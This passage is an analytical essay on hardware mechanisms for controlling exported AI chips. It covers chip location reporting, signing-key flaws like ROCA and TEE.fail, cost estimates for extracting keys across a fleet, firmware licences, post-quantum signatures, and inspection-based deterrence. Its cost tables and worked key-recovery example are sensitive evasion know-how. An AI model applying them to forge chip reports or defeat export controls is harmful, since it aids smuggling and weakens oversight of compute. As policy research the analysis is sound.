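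Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft bill allowed tracking through data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Only the signals would need a key in the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. This suggests that a chip can report its location, but it is no evidence that the chip's owner can't forge the report.

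CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* pointed out this gap in a draft of the bill, which did not say how anyone would verify a chip's location if attackers had compromised its trusted execution environment, or what would happen to users who faked the signals. One safeguard in the bill needs no key. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

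According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, that some customers outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. The rule applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The customer may be able to alter the result if the software relies on what the customer's computers report. If a key in each GPU signs the report, an auditor can trust it only as long as that key is secret.

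### An owner who wants the key extracted

Most people who had a chip affected by ROCA or TPM-Fail were potential victims, so they had a reason to fix the flaw. The owner of a controlled AI chip may instead benefit from a similar flaw. Publishing the flaw warns the regulator, but also shows the owner how to evade the controls.

Commercial chips offer limited protection against such an owner. CNAS says that manufacturers do not typically design these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim that its Confidential Computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering. O'Gara and colleagues explain that much of the earlier work on chip security aimed to protect users' data, whereas in these schemes "the users themselves could be attackers".

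CNAS sorts attackers by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. Some would spend little and take few risks. Others would spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and the most hostile would not care about being caught. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that breaks domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. They point out that dozens of people took part when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that broke it openly might use thousands.

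A stolen key is most useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, since a forged report has value only while the verifier believes it. A state that has openly left an agreement only needs its chips to keep running, so it would attack the licence check rather than forge reports.

The owner also has plenty of time and can buy spare chips to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip is used for about three years and that companies upgrade every two years. They argue this limits the damage, because attackers must start again if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last. They also suggest varying the design, so that one attack works on only some of the chips.

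The Infineon cases cast doubt on the first argument. The EUCLEAK flaw survived for 14 years and through four chip families because the manufacturer did not know about it. A new chip generation reliably removes only reported flaws, and a hostile owner who discovered one would keep it secret. Varied designs would help more, as long as they did not share a cryptographic library.

### The cost of breaking 100,000 keys

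Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, each with its own key, and wants to move 1,000 of them to a country where they are banned. To pass the location checks, it needs the keys of those 1,000 chips. The table shows what getting those keys might cost if the chips had a flaw like ROCA or TEE.fail. There is no public evidence that any AI chip has either.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

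- A chip costs $40,000. Actual prices vary with the model and the contract.
- With a flaw like ROCA, an average 2048-bit key costs $5,000 to factor on rented computers, or $120 in electricity for an attacker with idle machines. These are the 2017 prices with the later fourfold speed-up.
- An attack like TEE.fail takes $1,000 of reusable equipment and two hours of a technician's time per chip, at $100 an hour. The equipment cost comes from the researchers, but the labour is a guess.

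| | 1 chip | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $40,000 | $40 million | $4 billion |
| Flaw like ROCA, rented computers | $5,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| Flaw like ROCA, electricity only | $120 | $120,000 | $12 million |
| Attack like TEE.fail | $1,200 | $201,000 | $20 million |
| Flaw like ROCA in the licence issuer's key | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Extracting 1,000 keys with an attack like TEE.fail would add about 0.5% to the price of the chips, and factoring the keys on rented computers would add 12.5%. Neither cost would deter many smugglers.

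The TEE.fail figure is probably too low for a GPU. An AI chip usually has its main memory in the same package as the processor, where an interposer would be much harder to fit than in a server. Developing the first successful attack would also take far more than two hours.

Time limits the attacker as well. At two hours per key, one technician could extract 1,000 keys in a working year, so extracting all 100,000 in a year would take 100 technicians. Factoring 100,000 ROCA keys would take about 1.9 million CPU-years, or almost two years on a million processor cores.

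The last row of the table shows a much more serious failure. ROCA and TEE.fail affect every chip of a certain design, but the attacker must repeat the work for each key. If one key controls the whole fleet, the attacker does the work only once. If that attack cost $5,000, forging licences for 100,000 chips would cost five cents per chip. Intel's old anonymous attestation scheme and login tokens with a shared attestation key had a similar weakness, because an attacker with one stolen key could impersonate many devices.

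Software flaws can be easy to exploit on every chip, even if each has its own key. The owner of a computer with the 2026 slot flaw needs only a program that sends the right commands to the TPM, not a laboratory or factoring. Once someone has written that program, using it on another machine takes almost no extra work.

The number of keys an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne note that compromising one device might be enough to steal confidential data, such as the weights of an AI model, while evading a licensing scheme might require modifying thousands or millions of chips. Giving each chip its own key also makes a leak less disruptive to fix. If the regulator learns which 1,000 keys have leaked, it can revoke them while the other 99,000 chips continue to work.

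### Forcing an owner to install updates

After a flaw becomes known, a regulator can't rely on a hostile owner to install new firmware. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if a chip only has to report on its work, because each signed report shows which set of rules the chip followed. Voluntary updates are not sufficient if the chip has to enforce new rules, since the owner can keep the old firmware.

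CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from working if its firmware was out of date. Petrie and Aarne would use licences to force updates. Each licence specifies the lowest firmware version that may use it, so a chip with older firmware stops working when its current licence runs out. Owners can deliver licences and updates by any route, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

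If licences last three months, an owner can keep the flawed firmware for up to three months after the update appears. That is much shorter than the 12 months Intel now allows by default, but in the fleet example 100 technicians could still extract about 25,000 keys in that time. Shorter licences reduce this risk but create more work for honest owners.

After the update, the chip would also need a new key, as with a firmware-limited EK or Intel's TCB recovery. Neither step would fix a flaw in the hardware, such as the one behind TEE.fail.

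Owners might accept such a system more readily if they were sure that nobody could switch off their chips completely. Petrie and Aarne therefore discuss a basic set of rules that would always let a chip run at reduced speed. The issuer could not revoke these rules, so repairing a security flaw in them would require the owner's cooperation.

### What post-quantum signatures would change

Post-quantum signatures are designed to withstand a large quantum computer. The Trusted Computing Group added post-quantum algorithms to the TPM specification in March 2026, and Petrie and Aarne would ideally like them in AI chips too. These signatures would have stopped some of the exact attacks seen since 2017, but most of the underlying mistakes could happen again.

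ROCA would not have occurred with the main post-quantum schemes, because they do not use secret primes. But the elliptic-curve keys from the same chips were also sound, so avoiding the flaw did not require a post-quantum scheme. A manufacturer that took a similar shortcut with the random numbers for a post-quantum key could still make the key easy to guess.

TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK both exploited the nonce in ECDSA. ML-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures, does not use the nonce in the same way, so neither attack would work unchanged. But it also needs a new secret for every signature. In simplified form, the chip computes

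z = y + cs

where s is the private key, y is the new secret, and anyone can work out c and z from the signature. If y = 12, c = 2 and s = 3, then z = 18. An attacker who learns y computes (18 − 12) / 2 = 3, which is the private key. The real scheme uses long lists of numbers instead of single ones, but the chip has to guard y as carefully as an ECDSA chip guards its nonce.

Foreshadow and SGAxe read secrets from inside the processor, so a different signature scheme would not have stopped them. TEE.fail relied on recognising a pattern specific to elliptic-curve signing. With another scheme, the attackers would have needed to find a new pattern, but they could still have seen when a value repeated in the encrypted memory.

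Changing the signature scheme would not have fixed the slot flaw of 2026, because the TPM failed to check whether it held a key at all. Nor would it have fixed the decryption flaw, which affects RSA encryption. Replacing that encryption with ML-KEM would have stopped this particular attack.

For AI chips, post-quantum signatures matter most for licences. If the issuer's public key is stored in unchangeable memory, the issuer can't replace the key when a quantum computer becomes available. An attacker with one could then forge licences for every chip that contains the key.

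### AI-assisted cryptanalysis

In 2026, AI systems also began to find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes themselves. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

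In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One gets around older protections for signatures. The other concerns factoring many 1024-bit keys at once, which would matter to a large fleet whose chips all had them.

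Neither result breaks the 2048-bit RSA keys or the elliptic-curve keys in today's TPMs, and HAWK relies on a different mathematical problem from ML-DSA. The results also don't affect whether a chip leaks its key or certifies the wrong one. But what happened to HAWK is a reason not to build a single new scheme permanently into millions of chips. A chip could require two signatures on each licence, one post-quantum and one elliptic-curve, so that an attacker would have to break both.

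### Inspections and deterrence

Early supporters of these schemes asked for near-perfect security. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the device, even through highly sophisticated tampering. None of the chips in the cases since 2017 would meet that standard. A year later, Petrie and Aarne asked only that evasion not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances.

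Inspections can provide much of that deterrence, even if the keys are broken. In the fleet example, suppose an inspector picks 300 of the 100,000 chips at random and asks to see them. If 1,000 are abroad, each chip picked has a 99% chance of being present, and the chance that all 300 are there is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. The owner's stolen keys don't help, because the chips are still missing from their racks. But if only 10 chips are abroad, the chance of finding one missing falls to 3%, and the owner could plausibly report so few as lost or broken.

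Even a small chance of discovery can outweigh the gain if the penalty is large. Suppose the regulator would refuse new licences for the other 99,000 chips, which cost $3.96 billion. A 2% chance of discovery means an expected loss of about $79 million, roughly twice the price of the 1,000 smuggled chips. This assumes that the licence system still works and that the regulator would shut down so large a fleet.

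False reports of computing work are harder to catch, because the chips are where they should be. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that opening one leaves a permanent mark that an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals were apparently beatable, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips undetected. Seals would not reveal that the owner had factored a key or obtained it through software. To detect that, a verifier needs other evidence, such as intelligence, a whistleblower or measurements of power use that do not match the reported work.

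Petrie and Aarne compare their approach to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less attractive without achieving perfect verification. The comparison is not reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the convention. Such deterrence is more plausible against a company, whose employees can report violations and whose data centres a regulator can enter, than against a state that controls access to its own sites.

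CNAS proposes introducing the schemes in stages that reflect this difference. Firmware licences could come first, as an extra precaution for exports to countries where smuggling is a risk. Tamper-evident chips could follow where inspectors can visit. Only tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.
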